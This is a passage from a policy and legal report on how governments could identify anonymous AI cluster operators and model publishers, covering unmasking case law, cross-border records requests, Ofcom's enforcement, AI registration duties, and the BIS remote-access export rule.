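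English courts have a more direct remedy, the Norwich Pharmacal order, which can require an innocent third party mixed up in wrongdoing to name the wrongdoer. It is named after a company that wanted to know who was importing a chemical it had patented. In 1973, the House of Lords, then the highest court, ordered the customs authority to reveal the importers' names. The same remedy might identify an unknown importer of AI chips, but only if there were good evidence of a legal wrong.

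### The right to remain anonymous

In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), Alabama's attorney general demanded that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, hand over the names and addresses of all its members in the state. The NAACP refused, and a state court fined it $100,000. The US Supreme Court unanimously sided with the NAACP, reasoning that forced disclosure would discourage people from joining, since members whose names had become known had lost jobs and received threats. In 1995, the Court also protected a person who wrote anonymous political leaflets.

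State courts later had to decide when a plaintiff can unmask an anonymous critic on the internet. In *Dendrite* (2001), a software company asked a New Jersey appeals court for the identity of someone who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board. The court held that a plaintiff must try to notify the critic, specify the statements it objects to, and produce evidence for each part of its claim. The judge must then weigh the strength of the case and the need for the name against the right to speak anonymously. The company lost because it could not show that the posts had harmed it.

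Delaware's highest court simplified the test in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), in which a town councillor wanted to identify a blog commenter. The court kept the notice requirement and asked whether the plaintiff had enough evidence to survive a request to dismiss the case before trial. It dropped the final weighing because it found that the evidence requirement already protected the speaker.

Criminal investigators often face an easier test. In 2017, a federal appeals court ordered Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers, to identify eight anonymous reviewers for a grand jury investigating a government contractor for fraud. The judges asked only whether the investigation was in good faith. Courts have not settled which test a civil AI regulator would face, and the choice of test could decide the case if the regulator had a suspicion but little evidence.

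European human rights law also requires some weighing. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Austria because its courts had ordered a newspaper to identify people who had commented on politicians, without weighing the commenters' anonymity against the politicians' interests.

### Is publishing model weights speech?

The argument for treating model weights as speech relies partly on an analogy with source code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers likewise publish weights so that others can study, criticise and modify a model. The US Supreme Court has also described creating and sharing information as speech, and a file of weights is information.

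The main objection to treating model weights as speech is that nobody can read billions of numbers and understand what their publisher meant, the way a programmer can read source code. A training process set the numbers, so nobody chose them one by one, and people mostly download weights to run them. In 2001, another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on posting it, because the law targeted what the program did.

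The objection seems stronger for a bare file of weights. But publishers usually post the weights with a description, instructions and opinions about how people should use the model. Those are plainly speech, and the name on the hosting account would identify their author too. A court could therefore apply *Dendrite* or *Cahill* without deciding whether the weights themselves are speech.

These tests would not protect a publisher against good evidence of a breach. Suppose a pseudonymous account released a model and California's attorney general suspected that its training had passed the state's threshold of 10^26 operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as follows:

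training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the individual numbers in the weights, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. Anyone can count the parameters in a published model. If a model had 400 billion parameters and used all of them for every token, its training would have passed the threshold at about 42 trillion tokens. The weights do not reveal the number of tokens, so the attorney general would need other evidence, such as the publisher's own description or a comparison with similar models, to base the demand on much more than the model's size.

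### Subpoenas against critics

An agency can misuse a power to identify people, as recent disputes over US immigration enforcement show. The EFF reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) sent nearly 500 administrative subpoenas to Meta, Google and Twitter between 2018 and 2020. Some were routine, but ICE withdrew others after users or companies objected. The EFF, which campaigns against such demands, argues that the contested subpoenas exceeded ICE's legal authority and violated users' right to free speech.

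The New York Times reported in February 2026 that, in the preceding months, the Department of Homeland Security had sent technology companies hundreds more demands to identify ICE's critics. According to Engadget's *The DOJ is reportedly asking Reddit and X for the identities of anti-ICE posters*, Homeland Security withdrew its demands for the details of two of the targets, and the Justice Department then sought the same details with grand jury subpoenas, which are harder to resist. Both users had posted about an officer who had killed a woman in Minnesota, and both posts touched on where the officer lived or had lived. The government might call that a safety concern. The users' lawyers say the posts were lawful and contained no threat, and the subpoenas did not specify which laws the users had allegedly broken.

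An agency that withdraws a contested demand also prevents a judge from ruling on it, so the agency can send a similar one to someone without a lawyer. An AI regulator with broad power to identify publishers could use that power in the same way against an anonymous employee who leaks safety problems or a researcher who embarrasses a government supplier.

In April 2026, the Supreme Court made some of these demands easier to challenge. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed information, including donors' identities, from First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a group of anti-abortion pregnancy centres, while investigating whether it had misled people. First Choice sued in federal court, but the lower courts considered the suit premature because no judge had yet ordered the group to comply.

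The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, 2026) explains that the subpoena harmed First Choice as soon as the attorney general issued it, because it would deter donors from associating with the group. Justice Gorsuch compared the demand to Alabama's pursuit of the NAACP. He wrote that such demands can deter people even if only officials will see the names, according to Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026). A regulator's promise of confidentiality would therefore not fully resolve the problem.

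WHYY's *Supreme Court sides with N.J. anti-abortion center raising 1st Amendment fears* stresses that the ruling is a procedural victory. It lets First Choice sue but does not decide whether the subpoena was lawful. The ruling would help a volunteer AI project less if a regulator sought the members' names from the company that hosts its files, because the volunteers could object only if they found out in time. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to notify users before disclosing their data, except in emergencies or where the law forbids it. The two ICE critics could go to court because Reddit and X had told them about the subpoenas.

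## What happens when the operator or record-holder is abroad?

The owner of a hidden cluster may live in one country, keep the chips in another and pay for them through a bank in a third. A regulator can send a request to any country, but it generally cannot enforce an order there without that country's help. Its chances of getting the records therefore depend more on the record-holder's location than on the operator's.

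The simplest case is a foreign operator with domestic record-holders. If an overseas company rents the warehouse full of chips, the regulator can question the local landlord, electricity supplier and bank in the usual way. It will have difficulty later if their records lead only to a shell company registered abroad.

A domestic operator may instead rent chips from a foreign cloud provider. The regulator has authority over the operator but cannot use that authority without knowing who the operator is. It may still get the provider's records if the provider has a local office whose staff can access them. Otherwise, it has to ask the other country's government for help or ask the provider to share the records voluntarily.

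The hardest case is when the operator and the records are both abroad, such as when a foreign developer sells an AI service to local users from foreign servers. The law may apply to the service, but everyone who must answer the regulator's questions is beyond its enforcement powers.

### Group requests between tax authorities

Governments have no established system for requesting records about each other's AI operators, so the closest model again comes from tax. More than 140 countries and territories take part in the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters, which lets one tax authority ask another for information that is "foreseeably relevant" to the requesting country's taxes. According to the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that develops these standards, a request meets this test if there is a reasonable possibility, when the request is made, that the information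 will be relevant, even if it later turns out to be useless.

Since 2012, the OECD's guidance on its model tax treaty has expressly allowed requests for information about groups of unnamed people. The requesting country must describe the group in detail, explain what led to the request, and explain the law that applies. It must also give a factual basis for believing that the group has broken that law, and show how the information would help to check whether it has.

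In one example from the guidance, a foreign firm markets an investment with misleading claims that the income is tax-free. The tax authority has already found several investors, none of whom reported the income, and it asks for the names of the rest. The guidance accepts that request, but it treats a request to identify every resident with an account at a foreign bank as a fishing expedition when the authority's only reason is that the bank has many foreign customers.

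In November 2021, the EU Court of Justice decided a case that raised a similar question, C-437/19. Elvinger Hoss' *Exchange of information request to a group of persons not individually identified* (2022) describes the background. French tax officials knew that a Luxembourg company owned two properties in France, but not who was behind the company. French law required those people to declare the properties, so France asked Luxembourg for the names of the company's shareholders and beneficial owners. The company refused to provide them, and Luxembourg fined it.

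The court ruled that a country can identify people by shared characteristics instead of by name. The country must explain clearly that its investigation targets a limited group, and that it reasonably suspects them of breaching a specific legal obligation. The court also ruled that if a company holding the records first learns in court what the investigation is about, it must then have a chance to comply without a penalty. The EU had already added conditions much like the OECD's to its tax cooperation rules in March 2021, but they applied only from 2023.

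The French request closely resembles the warehouse case, in which the regulator knows of a shell company but not its owners. If a similar rule applied to AI and the law required those owners to register the cluster, the regulator would have a good chance of getting help. The case of the 5,000 missing chips would be harder, because the regulator could define a group of foreign distributors' customers but would also need evidence that people in that group had probably failed to register.

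### Australia's request about Shopify

A request that meets the international standard can still fail under the law of the country that receives it. In April 2022, the Australian Taxation Office asked Canada for information about merchants who used Shopify, the Canadian e-commerce company, and had customers with Australian billing addresses. It wanted the merchants' names, contact details and revenue from Australian customers over one year. Foreign sellers must register for Australia's goods and services tax once their sales to Australian consumers reach A$75,000 in any 12 months. Australia had data suggesting that some of the merchants had reached that threshold, but could not tell which.

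The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) applied to the Federal Court for permission to demand the records. Justice Régimbald heard the application together with the CRA's domestic one, which failed because the group it covered was unclear. He found the group in this application clear enough and would have approved the demand, even though a Shopify analyst estimated that only about 1 per cent of the Canadian accounts that sold to Australians reached A$75,000.

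He nevertheless refused permission in May 2025, because the Income Tax Act allows an unnamed persons requirement only to check whether people have met their duties under "this Act", and checking Australian tax did not qualify. The Act does let the CRA demand records about named people to carry out certain international agreements, including the tax convention. But in Canada, a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament puts it into a statute, and Parliament had done this only for demands about named people.

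The CRA pointed out that the convention does not let a country refuse a request just because it has no interest of its own in the information. Justice Régimbald replied that the convention also does not require a country to act against its own laws, so Canada could refuse Australia's request without breaking the treaty. A 2024 proposal would have added international agreements to the provision on unnamed people, but Parliament had not adopted it when he ruled. Kreklewetz notes that the CRA has appealed both this ruling and the domestic one. Both appeals appear to be undecided.

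The same gap could easily appear in an AI law. Suppose Canada created its own register of clusters and copied the wording of its tax law. If another country asked which customers of a Canadian cloud company had failed to register clusters as that country's law requires, the Canadian regulator could not demand the answer, even if both governments had signed a treaty promising to help. Countries that treat treaties the same way, such as the United Kingdom and Australia, would need to avoid this gap too. The provision that authorizes unnamed-person demands should expressly cover duties under listed foreign laws or agreements.

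The United States already has a law of this kind for consumer protection. Under the SAFE WEB Act of 2006, the Federal Trade Commission can use its investigative powers to help a foreign agency, even if the conduct would not break US law. The foreign agency must be investigating fraud, deception or conduct similar to what the Commission polices. The Act might cover an anonymous seller of fraudulent AI products, but probably not a failure to register a cluster.

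### Records on a foreign server

Shopify also argued that it could not simply hand over data held by its subsidiaries in Ireland and Singapore, which contract with most customers outside North America. Justice Régimbald was unconvinced because one of the company's analysts in Canada could open those records and had already answered legal requests about them. An earlier Canadian ruling on eBay had held that data on a foreign server can count as being in Canada if someone in Canada can access it.

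The US Congress settled a similar dispute with the CLOUD Act of 2018. Microsoft had refused to give prosecutors e-mails stored in Dublin, and an appeals court had sided with the company. The Act made clear that a provider covered by the Stored Communications Act must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it keeps the data. A US agency with the power to subpoena a cloud customer's name could therefore do so even if the customer's chips and account records were in Norway, as long as the provider was subject to US jurisdiction and controlled the records. The CLOUD Act does not itself give an agency that power, and it does not apply to chip sellers or landlords.

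The Act also allows foreign governments to send orders directly to US providers if they have an agreement with the United States, as the United Kingdom and Australia do. These orders are only for serious crime, which the British agreement defines as an offence punishable by at least three years in prison. Each order must identify a specific person, account, address, device or other identifier, and it cannot target Americans or anyone in the United States. British police might use one in the hospital case, where they have an account number and suspect a serious computer crime. A regulator could not use one to ask for a list of everyone who had rented more than 1,000 chips.

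A US provider may still choose to help a foreign regulator. The Stored Communications Act's ban on voluntarily giving account records to the government applies only to US authorities, so a cloud company can generally disclose a customer's name, though not the customer's files.

Since August 2026, authorities in most EU countries have also been able to use the EU's e-Evidence Regulation in criminal cases to order a service provider in another member state to produce data. Foreign providers that serve the EU must appoint someone there to receive these orders. Authorities do not need to name the user if the order is meant to identify that user. This would again help more with the hospital attack than with a civil duty to register.

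#### When local law forbids disclosure

A company that obeys one country's demand may break another country's law. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a company can send personal data out of the EU in response to a non-EU authority's order only if an international agreement or another ground in the regulation allows it. China's Data Security Law goes further and forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval.

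Courts do not always accept foreign laws against disclosure as an excuse. Justice Régimbald rejected Shopify's objection because the company listed five foreign privacy statutes but offered no evidence of how they applied, and its own transparency report showed that it had disclosed data in the countries concerned. US courts can also order disclosure despite a foreign ban, after weighing the interests of both countries.

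The best-known conflict over an unnamed-person demand involved the Swiss bank UBS. In 2008, a US court approved a John Doe summons for the names of Americans with undeclared accounts, which the government later estimated at about 52,000 accounts. Disclosing the names would have violated Swiss bank secrecy law, and Switzerland told the court that it would stop UBS from complying. The two governments settled in 2009, and Switzerland agreed to process a treaty request about roughly 4,450 of the accounts. A Swiss court then found that the settlement went beyond the existing tax treaty, and the Swiss parliament had to approve it before the handover could continue. The summons put pressure on UBS because the bank had a large business in the United States. A foreign cloud company with no US business would have much less reason to negotiate.

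### Serving an operator with no address

A regulator that wants to approach an unknown operator directly must first deliver its demand. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, can do this by e-mail, using the recipient's published contact address or, if there is none, any address it reasonably believes will reach them. The law treats the notice as delivered after 48 hours unless someone proves otherwise.

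In its *Confirmation Decision* (2026), Ofcom fined the operator of a pornography site called Fapello, whom it knew only through a Gmail address. The site had at least 650,000 visitors a month from the United Kingdom in late 2025. The person at the Gmail address replied that the site had no company behind it, and that a private individual living outside the United Kingdom did not have to give Ofcom personal details. Ofcom treated this person as the operator and imposed a £600,000 fine for failing to check users' ages, plus £30,000 for not answering its information notice. It also ordered the operator to provide a full legal name, with a penalty of £200 a day for up to 60 days.

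Ofcom was able to fine someone without knowing who they were, but collecting the money is harder. The fine for not responding was also only a twentieth of the fine for the main breach, though the Online Safety Act allowed a much larger one. An anonymous operator facing a penalty like that has good reason to stay silent and pay neither fine.

This method requires some means of contact. The operator of an AI website may publish an e-mail address, but whoever has the 5,000 missing chips probably hasn't published one. The UK Supreme Court recognised a similar limit on lawsuits in 2019, when it ruled that a crash victim could not sue an unidentified hit-and-run driver who could not be served with the claim form. A regulator that has no way to contact the person it is looking for has to go back to the record-holders.

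### Ofcom and 4chan

Ofcom's dispute with 4chan, an American message board, shows what can happen when a foreign company refuses to provide information. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records that Ofcom demanded the site's assessment of the risk from illegal content in April 2025 and later asked for 4chan's worldwide revenue. 4chan provided neither. In October, Ofcom fined it £20,000 plus £100 a day, and the daily penalty reached its maximum of £6,000 after 60 days. In March 2026, Ofcom fined it another £520,000 for breaching other duties, mainly for its lack of age checks.

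4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had meanwhile sued Ofcom in Washington. Curcio (2026) reports in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* that a federal judge dismissed the case in September 2026 because US law generally protects foreign government bodies from being sued. The judge did not decide whether the demands violated the companies' free speech rights or whether an American court would enforce the fines. Byrne (2026), who is 4chan's lawyer, argues in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* that the judge made clear that Ofcom would get a chilly reception. But the passage he quotes says only that the companies could seek the protection of American courts if Ofcom tried to collect. Still, US courts do not have to enforce foreign penalties, so Ofcom would have a difficult case.

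Ofcom seldom seeks the US government's help with its notices. Its reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026) shows that by late February 2026 it had sent 197 information notices to businesses with US addresses, none through the UK-US legal assistance treaty. That treaty covers criminal matters, so it would be poorly suited to most regulatory questions.

Ofcom had issued 31 fines to 11 providers by early October 2026, according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from the regulator's head of online safety to a parliamentary committee. The fines totalled more than £7 million, of which two providers had paid £135,000, or less than 2 per cent. Griffiths says some operators deliberately register in places where company registers require little information. To recover a debt abroad, Ofcom may have to identify the people responsible, find their assets and persuade a foreign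 court to recognise a British judgment.

The fines still seem to have changed some companies' behaviour. In LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines*, Ofcom's chief executive says two of the nine services with unpaid fines had introduced age checks and four had blocked British visitors. Companies with more to lose in Britain tend to fight in court instead. Meta, TikTok and X challenged Ofcom's information notices at the High Court in London and lost in October 2026, as The Indian Express' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against UK watchdog over online safety* reports.

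Blocking British visitors may satisfy a regulator that wants to protect British children, but it would not reveal who is training a dangerous model or stop the training. Ofcom can also ask a court to make payment firms, advertisers and internet providers stop serving a site in the United Kingdom, but this threat works only on operators that want British users or revenue. An operator that trains a model abroad and has no users yet would have little to fear. The regulator might then have the most leverage over the companies that supply the chips, especially where US export rules still apply to those chips in foreign data centres.

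## Can standing duties to register, report and identify customers do the job instead?

A standing duty can give a regulator records without the regulator having to issue a demand, go to a judge or ask another government for help. The law could require operators to report their own clusters, or require suppliers to identify their customers, or a statistical agency could survey the whole industry. Someone who wants to stay hidden will not cooperate with any of these measures. Whether a standing duty helps find that person therefore depends on what other people must report and whether anyone compares their answers.

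### Operators that report themselves

In September 2024, BIS, the US export control agency, proposed a self-reporting rule specifically for AI. US companies, and anyone else in the country, would have had to tell BIS each quarter if they had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquired a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or planned to do so within six months. Clusters counted only if their internal connections were faster than 300 gigabits per second, three times the speed specified in Executive Order 14110. BIS would then have sent companies questions on topics such as security and safety testing, and they would have had 30 days to answer.

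BIS expected no more than 15 companies to reach these thresholds. It probably could already have named them all, since a site with 100,000 H100s would draw around 140 megawatts and be very hard to conceal. Whoever has the 5,000 missing chips would not have had to report anything. BIS never completed the rule, which was meant to carry out part of the executive order that has since been revoked.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. The provider of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks after training passes 10^25 operations, or after it becomes clear that it will. At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, 5,000 H100s would reach that threshold in about 58 days. Whoever has the missing chips could soon have a duty to notify, provided they meant to offer the model in Europe. If the Commission learns of such a model without being notified, it can still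 classify the model as posing a systemic risk, which brings extra safety duties. This helps when a developer releases a model without telling the Commission, but not when the developer keeps it private.

The EU's revised Energy Efficiency Directive may be better at revealing data centres, although legislators did not write it for AI. It requires those with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report every year on their owner, operator, location and energy use, among other things. The 5,000 missing chips alone would draw up to 3,500 kilowatts, so their operator would have to report even if it never trained a model. The report would not show how many AI chips the site contained.

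California's law on frontier models, SB 53, also covers developers that have only begun to train a model above the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. They must publish basic facts about a new model and a way to contact them before releasing it, and they must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law doesn't require anyone to register a computing cluster or announce the start of a training run.

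New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended in 2026 to follow California's law more closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It comes closer to a register because large developers must identify themselves and their main owners in a statement filed with a new state office. But the $500 million threshold in both states counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so if a shell company trained the model, officials might have to find out who was behind it before they knew which duties applied.

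| Duty | What triggers it | Would it cover 5,000 H100s at one site? |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 US proposal (never completed) | 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second | Only after about 19 months of training |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | After about two months of training, if the model is for the EU market |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Yes |
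| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | After training begins, if the developer plans to pass the threshold |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | As in California, but only for large developers |

Self-reporting could make a later search much less intrusive, although it would not find a determined evader. Suppose an electricity supplier has 300 customers whose use resembles a data centre's, and 280 of them have registered. The regulator could give the supplier the list of registered sites and ask only about the other 20. Most of those 20 might be cold stores and factories, but the regulator would not have to collect records about the 280 registered businesses. This works only if the register covers sites of the size the regulator is looking for, because a register of 15 very large companies would exclude almost nobody from the search.

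### Cloud providers that identify their customers

A know-your-customer rule depends less on the operator's honesty, because the supplier has to do the checking. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed such a rule for US cloud providers and their foreign resellers. It would have required them to verify foreign customers' identities and keep records of their names, addresses, payment methods and IP addresses. They would have had to question American customers too, to find out which customers were foreign.

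The proposal began as a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, and Executive Order 14110 added a part about AI. If a foreign customer used a provider's computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have had to report the training run to the department, normally within 15 days. The report would have described the run and identified the customer, so the government would have received names without first having to suspect anyone.

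The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, objected that this conflicted with communications privacy law. The Stored Communications Act restricts what cloud providers may tell the government about their customers, and it has no general exception for reports that an agency requires by regulation. The Act might still have applied even though the customers were foreign, since a federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that it protected an Indian citizen's e-mails in a Microsoft account.

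The department could have answered that it based the proposal on a 1977 law on national emergencies, which lets the president require people to keep records of certain foreign transactions and hand them over. A court would have had to decide whether that general power overrides a later statute written specifically to protect customer records, and the privacy statute seems stronger.

The objection applies much more to the automatic reports than to the identity checks, because a provider that verifies a customer and keeps the documents discloses nothing to the government. An agency investigating a breach could then subpoena the name, address and payment details. Lawmakers who want a know-your-customer rule could therefore require providers to keep the records and disclose them only in response to individual demands, or they could amend the Act to allow automatic reports.

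The Commerce Department does not appear to have completed the rule. Even if it had, the rule would not have required a US company training a model on rented chips to identify itself beyond showing that it was not foreign.

### Chip sellers that check the cloud provider

In November 2026, the US government gave part of this job to the companies that sell the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November, before the public could comment. It is now the most important know-your-customer rule written for AI computing, although its purpose is to keep computing power from China and other restricted countries, not to identify AI developers in general.

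The rule adds section 744.24 to the US export regulations. It requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre that the supplier knows provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) counts 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. It also notes that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them.

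If a data centre later begins to provide that much computing to restricted companies, whoever owns or operates the chips already there must also obtain a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Data centres that were already doing so must obtain one by 17 February 2027, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that applying by then is not enough. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

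#### From 12 million to 758 chips

The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", or TPP. The TPP of a chip is its peak speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it is working with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 at either 16-bit or 8-bit precision, so the measure avoids the argument over precision that Executive Order 14110 left open. To get the aggregate figure, a company adds up the TPP of all the chips in question. The threshold in H100s is:

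12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The 2024 proposal used operations per second. Dividing the H100's TPP by 16 gives its 16-bit speed, 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, so the equivalent calculation is:

10^20 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips

Using 8-bit speeds would halve that figure, but the new threshold would still be far lower. Newer hardware reaches the new threshold with fewer chips. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or five of its 72-chip GB200 racks, would exceed it.

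The new rule's threshold is based on how much computing a data centre provides to restricted companies, whereas the 2024 proposal's was based on the size of a cluster. Operators therefore do not have to register every cluster of 758 chips. The operator of a site with 50,000 H100s could rent 700 to a Chinese company and the rest to companies from other countries without reaching the threshold. The 5,000 missing chips are more than six times the threshold, but they would trigger registration only if they were abroad and enough of them served restricted companies.

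The threshold is very low for a rule meant to stop the training of advanced models. At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration never enforced and has now repealed, let each customer receive the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s (26.9 million TPP) a year without a licence. A low threshold makes it harder to avoid the rule by dividing a large job among several data centres, but it also makes sellers check many more ordinary customers. A site with only 758 H100s would also be difficult to find from outside.

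The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones that share resources and balance work between them, so dividing the chips among several buildings that operate as a unit would not avoid the rule. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that it is unclear whether a data centre must add up the computing it provides to separate restricted companies. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rented 300 H100s, the total would exceed the threshold, but no single company would.

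#### Customers' customers

A developer from a restricted country might try to avoid the rule by paying someone else to rent the chips. Suppose a start-up in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre to train a model for a Chinese company. The data centre's only direct customer is the start-up, which is not from a restricted country, but the rule still applies if the seller of the chips knows about the arrangement. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as looking through the direct customer. This approach covers customers that help to train models for restricted companies or merely supply them with models.

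A chip seller would normally know little about such an arrangement, so the rule requires it to obtain information about the checks that the data centre makes on its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that BIS expects the seller to keep records of this. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the seller must resolve the problem before shipping the chips. Otherwise, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use.

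Under ordinary export law, knowledge already includes awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. The new presumption goes further because a seller can be in breach even if it has no evidence of a restricted customer and knows only that a data centre would not answer. The seller can still try to resolve the doubt in another way, apply for a licence or refuse the sale.

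Earlier guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security listed warning signs that fit a shell company: an unknown installation address, a parent company whose headquarters the seller cannot determine, a buyer with little or no online presence, and a private home as the address for more chips than one person would use. In the warehouse case, a seller following this guidance should have hesitated before delivering anything.

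The rule's main advantage over a register is that BIS does not have to find the operator first. A foreign data centre that refuses to describe its customer checks may lose its supply of chips, whereas an operator that ignores a register may lose nothing unless somebody notices. The rule can also produce evidence for a later search, because BIS could ask a chip seller which buyers had refused to answer and what the others had said.

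That evidence might not contain the name BIS wants. The rule asks for information about the data centre's checks, and a seller could perhaps comply by describing the procedures and their results without listing customers. A front company could also give false answers. The presumption covers missing information, so a seller that received convincing forged ownership records would be better off than one that received nothing. The rule also does little about chips that were smuggled or resold before anyone asked these questions. Their current owner is supposed to apply for a licence if the use changes, but this again relies on self-reporting.

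Chip sellers should have less trouble with the Stored Communications Act than cloud providers did under the 2024 proposal. The Act generally lets a provider give account records to a private company, so a foreign data centre could describe its customers to Nvidia or Dell without breaking that law, although European privacy law or the data centre's own contracts might forbid this. No court appears to have considered this arrangement.

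#### Reports on five countries

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent do not need this licence, but their suppliers must report the shipments to BIS every month. So each lawful shipment to these countries should produce either a licence application or a report.

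These may be the rule's most useful records for a regulator. If an inspector found 1,000 unexplained H100s in Malaysia, BIS could look for a matching shipment in its own files before questioning any seller. A match would show who was supposed to receive the chips. If there was no match, the chips probably arrived before the rule took effect or without the required paperwork. Smugglers will not file reports, though, and a chip delivered legally to Malaysia could leave the country the following week.

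BIS had already attached a related condition to exports of certain chips to China itself. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, a company applying to export them must show that the recipient will rigorously screen its customers to prevent banned parties from using the chips remotely.

#### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control the export and re-export of goods and their transfer within a foreign country. BIS's authority over what a foreign data centre does with chips it already owns is less clear. BIS used to take a narrow view. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export rules did not cover providing computing power, since the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

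Members of Congress also seemed to think BIS needed a new law. On 12 January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill would authorize BIS to regulate remote access alongside exports and transfers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it believed it lacked this power. The bill has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

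The rule tries to avoid the problem by regulating the chips instead of the rental service. BIS reasons that it may require a licence when a supplier knows that goods are going to a prohibited use, and that a change from a permitted to a prohibited use is itself a transfer within the country. The first argument is fairly strong, because BIS has long restricted goods by their intended use, such as in weapons programmes. The second is weaker, because when a data centre in Malaysia accepts a new Chinese customer, the chips stay in the same racks and belong to the same company, so it is hard to identify a transfer.

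BIS also maintains that a 2023 rule already required a licence when a restricted company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing. It says companies that broke this rule should report themselves. National Law Review describes BIS's position as retroactive, since many companies understood from BIS's public statements that such rentals were lawful. A company facing a penalty for a 2024 rental could reasonably argue that it had no fair warning.

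The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Such disagreement would not affect the rule's legality, but BIS's earlier advice and its support for the bill would help anyone who challenged the rule in court.

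Companies may not bring such a challenge for some time. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the general statute people use to challenge US regulations. A company could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers altogether, or wait to raise the challenge until BIS tried to penalise it. Until a court rules, a chip seller has good reason to comply, because it risks large penalties and needs BIS's approval for other sales.

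The dispute also affects demands for information. If a court decided that BIS could regulate only the sale of the chips, not their later use, BIS would have much less reason to ask who was renting chips that a data centre had bought lawfully years before.

### Surveys by a statistical agency

An agency can run a survey without suspecting anyone of a breach and without anyone having a duty to register. The closest examples come from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, which has tried to measure the electricity used by cryptocurrency miners and is now doing the same for data centres. Cryptocurrency mines and data centres are both buildings full of computers that run day and night, but neither survey is designed to regulate AI.

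In January 2024, the EIA announced an emergency survey of 82 cryptocurrency mining companies. It wanted each company to report monthly for six months on where its sites were, how much electricity they used, who supplied it and how many mining machines they had. Companies had to answer or face a civil penalty of more than $10,000 for each day of delay.

US agencies must normally publish a proposed survey, invite comments and obtain approval from the White House budget office. The EIA asked to skip most of this process because a sharp rise in the price of bitcoin was encouraging more mining and cold weather was straining the electricity grid. The budget office agreed. On 22 February, an industry group called the Texas Blockchain Council and the mining company Riot Platforms sued in federal court in Texas. They argued that there was no emergency and that the survey would force miners to disclose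 confidential information.

The judge temporarily blocked the survey the next day, finding that the plaintiffs would probably succeed. On 1 March, the EIA agreed to abandon the emergency survey, which was meant to deliver figures within weeks. It also agreed to destroy the answers it had already received and start again with the normal period for public comment.

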